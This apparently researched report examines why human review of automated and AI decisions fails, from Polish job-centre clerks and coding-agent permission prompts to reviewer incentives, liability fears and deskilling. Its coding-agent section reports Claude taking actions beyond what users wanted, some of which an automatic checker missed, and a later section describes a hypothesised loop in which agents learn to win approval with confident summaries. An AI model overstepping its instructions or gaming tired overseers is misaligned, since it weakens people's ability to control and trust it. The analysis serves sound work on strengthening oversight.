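A clerk interviewed each person and recorded the answers by choosing from fixed lists, for example one of 22 obstacles to finding work. The software then calculated a profile, which the clerk could accept or refuse. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks refused just under 1 in 100 profiles. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's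 category, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

The clerks apparently did not accept the profiles out of trust. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. *How context matters* (2025), a study of oversight in welfare administration, notes that earlier research had focused on people's cognitive limitations. Long queues and a supervisor's disapproval can explain why someone would approve a result they consider useless, but cognitive limitations cannot.

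The national override rate also hides differences between offices. AlgorithmWatch found that in many offices the computer effectively made the decision, while in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some clerks adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. If they did this by choosing different answers in the interview, the statistics would count the result as agreement with the software.

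The labour ministry had presented the tool as advisory, with staff making the final decision. But it also wanted more uniform decisions, and every override made them less uniform. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The ruling did not concern how clerks reviewed the results. Clerks probably rubber-stamped results in the offices where the computer decided, but without records of individual cases or the time spent on them, there is not enough evidence to say this happened nationwide.

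### Permission prompts from coding agents

AI coding agents write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Many show the user a command and ask for permission before running it. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were accepting 93 per cent of permission prompts.

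By August 2026 the approval rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so approving nearly all of them could be sensible. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so they do not approve everything.

Anthropic also ran a test with known errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked it. The company's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The overlap follows from the published counts:

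| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If they had checked everything auto mode allowed, they would therefore have stopped only another 6 dangerous commands, fewer than half as many as if their errors had been independent of auto mode's.

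The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but so could a difference between testers, because those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Because the commands were clearly dangerous, most testers who approved them probably had not read them properly. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, and some may have read the command and assumed it was harmless there. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default on several of its plans. The test is evidence that the testers were probably rubber-stamping, while the 97 per cent approval rate is only a reason to suspect that ordinary users do the same. Neither figure shows how long people spent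 on each prompt.

In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that auto mode also misses some overreach, letting through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned that auto mode cannot replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### When volume exceeds capacity

Conscientiousness can't make up for the Polish clerks' lack of time. A reviewer who must make 500 decisions in a seven-hour day has 50 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper examination takes five minutes, the reviewer can either examine 84 cases and approve the other 416 without examining them, or give all 500 a sixth of the time they need.

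Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns this arithmetic into a general condition for real review:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs to review in a given period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. In the example, V × L is 2,500 minutes and C is 420. Naito argues that review becomes a formality once V × L persistently exceeds C. The organisation may not notice, because it learns mainly from the errors its reviewers catch, and they catch a smaller share as they hurry.

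The argument assumes that people or organisations remain accountable for errors, that review capacity grows slowly, and that anyone can submit more work with little effort. Patent offices fit this description. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press blamed AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes settings where a mechanical check can establish that an output is correct. He also excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its caseload.

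The argument still holds if review capacity grows, provided that the load grows faster. Naito assumes that hiring and training add a roughly constant amount of capacity each year, while the load grows by a constant percentage, so the load always overtakes capacity eventually. For example, if reviewers start with twice the capacity they need and the load grows by 30 per cent a year, it will eventually exceed what they can handle, even with steady hiring.

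| Growth in review capacity | Years until the load exceeds it |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| 10% of the starting capacity added each year | 3.9 |
| 10% a year, compounded | 4.1 |
| 30% a year, compounded | Never |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the assumption about hiring. An organisation that earns money from each case could hire reviewers in proportion to its cases, at least until it ran out of qualified people. Cigna's review capacity was limited largely by what it chose to pay for. Its 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours to review at five minutes each, or the full-time work of about 90 doctors for two months. Muney objected to the expense of hiring many more doctors and called individual review inefficient.

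Software can also reduce the load, as triage did in the Swedish mammography trial. Naito replies that a single reduction only postpones the problem. But by his own formula, permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent would postpone it by 11.4 years at 30 per cent annual growth. By then the load would have grown twentyfold, and few organisations can be confident of a forecast that far ahead.

He also objects that someone has to verify any AI that verifies other AI. People can do this by testing the checker on a sample of cases with known answers, and the sample does not have to grow in proportion to the number of cases the checker handles. Such a test estimates how often the checker fails, but it cannot satisfy a rule that requires a person to examine each case.

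"Nominal" is also too strong a word when the load is only slightly too high. Reviewers with 90 per cent of the time they need can still examine most cases properly. Naito cites evidence of a more gradual decline among patent examiners, who searched less and granted more patents when a promotion reduced their hours per application. The patents they granted were also less likely to be valid.

For a governance office, the most important premise is that submissions take little effort to produce. Managers can limit how many AI proposals each department submits, so the volume need not exceed what reviewers can handle. They have less control over an agent that generates hundreds of permission prompts a day, unless they change which actions require permission.

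### When a quick approval is reasonable

Examining a case is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × d × H > c

Here p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer would catch the error, H is the harm it would do, and c is the cost of examining the output. Suppose one command in 1,000 is wrong, a careful reader would catch 80 per cent of these, and reading a command costs 50 pence of a programmer's time. If a mistake would cause £20 of rework, reading prevents an average of 1.6 pence of harm per command, so approving without reading is sensible. If a mistake would destroy a customer database worth £100,000, reading prevents an average of £80 of harm per command.

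This defence requires someone to separate minor mistakes from serious ones before the prompts reach the user. A person who has just approved 50 harmless commands without reading them will probably not read the dangerous one either. Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions by rule. It lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, because programmers can review and undo those edits, but it examines most commands that could do damage elsewhere. An organisation can likewise let through the types of case that are not worth the time to examine, and record that nobody reviewed them. Requiring a click for those cases wastes time and falsely suggests that someone examined them.

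Naito gives a reason for caution even when the tool has a lower error rate than people. If the error rate halves from 2 to 1 per cent while the volume triples from 1,000 to 3,000, errors rise from 20 to 30. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much good the extra 2,000 outputs do and who would otherwise have handled those cases.

Who pays for mistakes also matters. Before Cigna added certain tests to its PXDX list, it paid for them without reviewing the claims, because a review could cost more than the bill. That was reasonable, since Cigna itself lost the money if a claim was unjustified. When it began to deny claims without review, patients paid for the errors. Patients could appeal a denial, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent to do so, according to a company document that ProPublica found. One patient who appealed, himself a doctor, waited seven months for an outside reviewer to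 rule that his $350 blood test had been necessary.

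## Incentives to check a tool that is usually right

Checking a tool's output takes a reviewer time and concentration, while the harm it prevents usually falls on someone else. An employer can try to encourage checking by paying for good results, but this works less well as the tool improves. When errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything has almost as good a record as one who checks carefully, so the employer must pay a great deal to get careful checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

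According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing this cost may rationally delay adopting a better tool, do without reviewers and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged. There is some evidence that better tools reduce effort. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI advice. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed the advice blindly, while those whose AI was right only 75 per cent of the time were more alert and critical.

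### Why the reward has to grow

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse the problem with a simple model. A tool gives the wrong answer with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and in the simplest version e is also her chance of finding and correcting an error when there is one. Effort costs her e²/2, so each additional bit costs more than the last. The final answer is right with probability 1 − p + pe. If her employer pays a reward R for each correct result, her expected gain per case is:

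R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A small increase in effort earns her Rp per unit of effort and costs her e per unit. She raises her effort until the two are equal, at e = Rp. The table shows what is needed for an effort of 0.5, with amounts in pounds.

| Tool's error rate | Reward per correct result | Expected pay per case | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5 | £4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | £50 | £49.75 | 5 |
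| 0.1% | £500 | £499.75 | 0.5 |

Almost all of this money rewards the tool's accuracy. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a reviewer who checked nothing would still earn £499.50 per case, and she would earn only 25p more by checking. The employer pays about £1 million for each corrected error, compared with £95 at an error rate of 10 per cent.

Yin and colleagues also prove a general theorem about pay that depends only on which results turn out to be right, including bonuses for overall accuracy, pay based on spot checks of a random sample, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. For a reviewer who values each extra pound equally, expected pay must be at least C log(1/p), where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort required. This minimum grows without limit as errors become rarer, but much more slowly than the rewards in the table. Each tenfold fall in the error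 rate adds a fixed amount to the minimum but multiplies the simple reward by ten.

The proof requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by adapting the rule to it. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a bonus of about £824 for getting every case in a batch of 1,000 right would also produce an effort of 0.5, at an expected cost of 50p per case. But someone would have to establish the right answer in all 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who made the intended effort would still miss the bonus 39 per cent of the time. The model also leaves out fines and dismissal, which could motivate reviewers without large payments.

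Bastani and Cachon advise favouring tools with predictable weaknesses. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of cases, where it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The employer can then pay £5 per correct result in that tenth alone. This corrects the same number of errors for an average of less than 50p across all cases, instead of about £50. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon adds that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will help. In the model, halving the cost of effort halves the necessary reward, although the reward still rises as errors become rarer.

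### Planted test cases

Yin and colleagues propose planting cases with known errors in the ordinary queue, which they call sentinel tasks. The software deliberately shows a wrong answer in a share r of cases, and the reviewer earns a bonus b whenever she corrects one. Her expected gain from checking is rbe − e²/2, so she chooses:

e = rb

The tool's error rate no longer affects her incentive to check. If 5 per cent of cases are tests and the bonus is £10, her effort is 0.5 and her expected bonus is 25p per case. She gained the same 25p from checking when the reward was £500, but the employer no longer pays for answers that the tool got right by itself.

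Planted tests reduce what an organisation must pay reviewers to check, but they don't make checking more useful. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a batch of 1,000 cases that includes 50 tests contains about one real error, which the reviewer has an even chance of catching. The organisation therefore pays more than £500 in bonuses for each real error corrected, compared with about £5 at an error rate of 10 per cent. Wages and the cost of preparing the tests are extra.

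The calculation assumes that reviewers know the rules and do whatever earns them the most. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey, protein and income data, but with simulated reviewers who followed the model. They report that it cut the budget needed for a given precision by 70 to 80 per cent in two of these tests, which is a prediction for real reviewers. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the model predicted. Professional pride or concern for tenants may also lead real reviewers to check more than the model predicts when there is no bonus.

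Reviewers may also misjudge how often the tool is wrong, a problem that *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds to Bastani and Cachon's analysis. If the reward is £50 per correct result, a reviewer who thinks a tool is wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 1 per cent, will make an effort of 0.05 instead of 0.5. With planted tests, her effort depends instead on how common she thinks the tests are.

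The reviewer's effort also depends on whether she can recognise the tests. If she thinks an ordinary case has a 4 per cent chance of being a test, her effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always spot a test, she has no financial reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues think the hardest tests to recognise are old cases in which the tool made a genuine mistake, but an office needs a stock of them. It is easier to create a test by altering a correct answer, though the result may look odd. They argue that this matters less when finding an error is the hard part, as in proofreading, because the reviewer still has to read the text to find it.

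A more serious problem is that the model treats effort as a single quantity, whereas real reviewers choose what to look for. If the planted letters in a housing office always contain a wrong date, reviewers will learn to check dates and may skim the legal advice. The tests then reward them for finding the kinds of error the office already knows about. Someone must also stop a planted letter from going out when the reviewer misses the error.

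Planted tests suit output review better than proposal review. An office that considers 40 proposals a year would need to plant two fictitious ones to reach a rate of 5 per cent. Each would take a lot of work to make convincing, and a reviewer who telephoned the supposed owner would soon discover that the proposal was fictitious.

### Fictitious threats in airport baggage

Airport security has long used a version of the planted test called threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the software displays a message that the threat was fictitious. Supervisors can use the results to train and assess screeners, so the incentive does not have to be a cash bonus for each threat detected.

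Projecting fictitious threats into X-ray images of bags might help even if screeners did not care about their results, because it makes targets more common and so may weaken the low-prevalence effect. However, airports cannot do this for half of all bags, so the improvement will probably be smaller than the laboratory experiments suggest.

The effect of projection on the detection of real threats is hard to measure because real bombs are rare. A higher hit rate on projected images could mean that screeners have become more alert or that they have learned what projected images look like. A better test would send people with dummy weapons through checkpoints with and without projection and compare how many weapons screeners missed. Even a good result would not transfer directly to a housing office, where reviewers have to compare a letter with a file rather than recognise a forbidden object.

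### Paying people to answer for themselves

An employer could also pay reviewers for working out their own answer, which Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues tried with real participants. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the choice between accepting a tool's answer and solving the case oneself. A person who wants the highest payoff accepts when:

tool's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − (cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one))

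Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving a case takes effort worth 1.2p. Solving it is then worthwhile only if that raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who would be right 75 per cent of the time should therefore accept the answer of a tool that is right 60 per cent of the time, because the gain from solving the case is only 15 points. People can over-rely on a tool in this way without automation bias or excessive trust.

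The researchers recruited 180 people online and divided them equally among three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept that answer or choose one themselves. The standard scheme paid 6p for any right answer. The flat bonus scheme paid 3p for a right answer and another 3p if participants had chosen it themselves. The targeted scheme paid 3p for a right answer and another 6p if participants had chosen it themselves and the AI had low confidence on that image. The maximum payout was £1.80 in all three schemes.

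| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| "Independent" answers that matched the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but accuracy barely changed. This is partly because some participants clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus, as several admitted. The last row overstates how often this happened, because people who solve more images will also reach the AI's answer more often on their own. A bonus for correcting planted errors would remove the reward for copying, since the tool's answer to a planted case is always wrong.

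Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved decisions, mainly on images that people classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. They report these differences as statistically significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise results. But the overall gain is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group an ordinary comparison could not distinguish it from chance. The larger gain on images that people classify better is uncertain for the same reason. The fall in acceptance is large enough that any reasonable analysis would detect it.

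The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and participants completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16 with standard pay. An office would have to decide whether slightly more accurate decisions are worth a longer queue. It would also need a tool whose stated confidence matches its real accuracy, since the bonus depends on it.

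### Targets and the cost of disagreeing

Many reviewers earn a fixed salary and respond to other pressures, such as targets for the number of cases they close. A target discourages checking, because time spent on one case is lost for the next. The five-minute limit in the image experiment served the same purpose. In the model of planted tests, suppose that each unit of effort also reduces the reviewer's payoff by t through missed targets. Her effort falls from rb to rb − t. If 5 per cent of cases are tests, the bonus is £10 and t is 0.3, her effort drops from 0.5 to 0.2, even if the workload would allow a proper review.

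Reviewers may also fear being blamed for overruling the tool. Researchers have used invented malpractice cases to study this fear among doctors. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain case, but the share of jurors who sided with the patient varied with what the AI had found. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), it was 56.3 per cent when there was no AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and 72.9 per cent when the AI had found it.

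This gives doctors a reason to act on an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. They can order another scan, and the patient bears the anxiety and much of the cost. Grayson Baird, who worked on these studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial rejected most of the software's highest-risk warnings. If they had feared a lawsuit over each rejection, they might have recalled many more healthy women.

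Two changes made mock jurors more lenient towards the radiologist. The first was telling them how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, only 34 per cent of the jurors told this sided with the patient. The second was having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result as well as after. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist had rejected the warning. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The experiment cannot show whether the second reading or the independent first opinion made the difference. Reading every scan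 twice also takes time that a hospital may not have.

The evidence on treatment decisions is more mixed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

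Doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose were rated 0.5 to 0.7 points less reasonable than those who accepted it. Those who rejected it had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from disagreeing with the AI. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who followed it and doctors who kept to standard care received equivalent ratings in all three groups. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives doctors little extra reason to reject unusual advice, even when it is wrong.

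These are judgements about short invented cases in which the patient always came to harm, not trial verdicts. Bettelheim (2026) notes in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that there are few legal precedents. But doctors may act on the fear of liability before any court confirms it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who read scans remotely, 21 of 65 were concerned about their legal position when they overruled the AI.

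The American Medical Association wants laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. The effect of such laws on checking would depend on their wording. A law that protected only doctors who had followed a faulty tool would make it even safer to agree with the tool, while doctors who overruled it could still be held liable.

Reviewers in a governance office rarely face lawsuits, but they can still have more to lose by overriding the software than by agreeing with it. A reviewer who blocks a product that the software rated "low risk" has to explain the delay to an annoyed product team, while one who approves it can point to the rating if something goes wrong. Printing the software's known error rate beside the rating would weaken that excuse and might make an override easier to defend.

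## Loss of attention and skill among reviewers

Reviewers with good reason to check a tool can still become worse at checking it. Their attention may fail within half an hour, though a rest break can restore it. If they only watch a process run, they may lose track of what it is doing and be unable to take over. Over months or years, their skills may also fade from lack of practice, which rest cannot replace, and people who learn the job with the tool may never acquire those skills.

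### Watching and losing track

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments from 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

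Someone who reviews letters must make a decision on each one, so the half-hour limit does not directly apply. The reviewer's attention can still decline, particularly when harmful letters are rare.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state. Someone who has only been watching must build the same picture after the alarm sounds, when there may be no time. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it.

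A reviewer can judge a housing letter from the letter and the tenant's file, without having seen earlier letters. But the safety of a coding agent's fortieth command may depend on the previous 39. Supervising an agent is therefore more like monitoring an industrial plant than reviewing letters, even though each command arrives as a separate request for approval.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's central argument is that automation removes the practice operators need for the work it leaves them. The machine takes over routine control, and the operator steps in when it fails. Something is then usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may require the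 greatest investment in training.

Her examples came from factories and aircraft. The premises apply less evenly to case review.

| Premise | Monitoring a process | Reviewing every case |
|---|---|---|
| Software does the routine work | Yes | It produces the answers, but people still judge them |
| People deal only with rare failures | Yes | No, unless triage removes the ordinary cases |
| Failures demand unusual skill | Yes | Often, because a wrong answer can look plausible |
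| People lose the practice they need | Yes | Only if they stop working out answers themselves |

An official who reads each application before looking at the software's score practises scoring on every case. Skimming the form after seeing the score gives little practice, even over the same number of applications.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It was switched on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months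 after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so other changes that winter could explain the fall. Sánchez lists time trends, season and the mix of patients. The later patients were younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the records lacked a reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases, so the groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss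 of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have changed how they searched. In a letter published under the study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. The researchers consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

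The number of advanced adenomas (the kind more likely to become cancer) found per examination stayed at about 0.06, which is compatible with that reading. But the margin of error was about half that figure, and nobody measured where the doctors directed their attention. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń's team called its work hypothesis-generating. The team had also noted that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

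A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
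|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors clearly improved while using AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their later unaided performance was about the same as at the start. This is less reassuring than it looks, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and the margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. AI had also not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

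The two findings could both be correct, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. An office whose reviewers use a tool every day is more like the Polish centres. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite Okumura and colleagues, who found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. Doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could have hidden a loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reasonably calls the evidence inconsistent.

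### Skills that never form

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence that AI help can stop people learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, an add-on for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

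The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not. The largest gap was in debugging, the ability to find and diagnose errors, which anyone reviewing AI-written code needs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and had no obvious commercial interest in this result.

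Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
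| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more eager to learn. The participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study. Because the quiz followed immediately, it measured what people had learned in 35 minutes at most, and it cannot show what happens to a reviewer's skills over several years.

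*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports mixed results from other trials. In a trial with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues also found that people performed worse on their own after AI help, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts benefited most.

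Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial of GPT-4 maths tutors with about a thousand school pupils. Compared with no AI, an ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable loss in the exam. An organisation training reviewers therefore has some control over how well they learn, because it can choose a tool that withholds the answer until the trainee has attempted one.

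### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to approve an agent's actions, understand its plan and judge its results, often while it produces material faster than anyone can read. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what it planned. As they do less of the analysis themselves, they become less able to step in.

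Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident summary, training could favour agents that write confident summaries, and later users would find it even easier to approve without reading. Nobody has yet shown that overseers' fatigue causes this in a deployed agent; the argument combines separate findings on tired reviewers and training on human approval.

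Much of the evidence for the wider claim concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised it. A programmer with a coding agent does both, but a compliance officer who oversees a tool that other staff use only supervises, and may keep the relevant skills in practice through other work.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, though it used a much simpler tool.

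Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem, but note that people rarely study explanations closely and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect oversight to become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people intend. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on users' preferences depends on the same judgements that fatigue makes worse. The point about current rules is the weakest, since a legal duty to provide overseers does not make them effective.

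### Where experienced reviewers come from

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Governance offices may face the same problem. A KPMG partner wrote in Business Today in October 2026 that credit analysts and claims specialists built their judgement by doing junior work, which is often the first to be automated. Fan cites early studies that found that junior hiring declined at firms adopting AI. These studies do not measure whether firms are running short of competent reviewers.

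If an office stops hiring juniors, a shortage of reviewers could take years to appear. Suppose an office needs six reviewers and each stays for ten years, so it must replace three every five years. If a reviewer first needs five years of casework, and half the juniors leave before then, the office must hire six juniors every five years, even if software could do all the juniors' work. If it stops hiring, the juniors already in training will fill the vacancies for about five years. After that, new recruits will need another five years to become reviewers.

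AI might shorten that training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that trainees and less experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It does not establish whether using AI makes them better when they work without it, which the analysis identifies as the priority for future research.

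An office also needs to know which candidates have the skill themselves, because good AI-assisted work cannot show whether they do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major contests that prohibit AI. One explanation is that qualifying for such contests selects for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The study is observational, but it gives an office a reason to test prospective reviewers without the tool.

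### Rotation and unaided practice

Researchers have proposed many ways to preserve skill but tested few of them. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods without AI and to audit performance separately with and without it.

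The Polish study offers incidental evidence on whether regular practice without AI preserves doctors' skill. After the software arrived, the doctors did 648 of the examinations studied without AI and 734 with it. If AI caused the fall in detection, regular unaided work did not prevent it. A lack of feedback may be one reason, since a doctor who overlooks a growth may never learn of it. Bainbridge held that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on how well it works.

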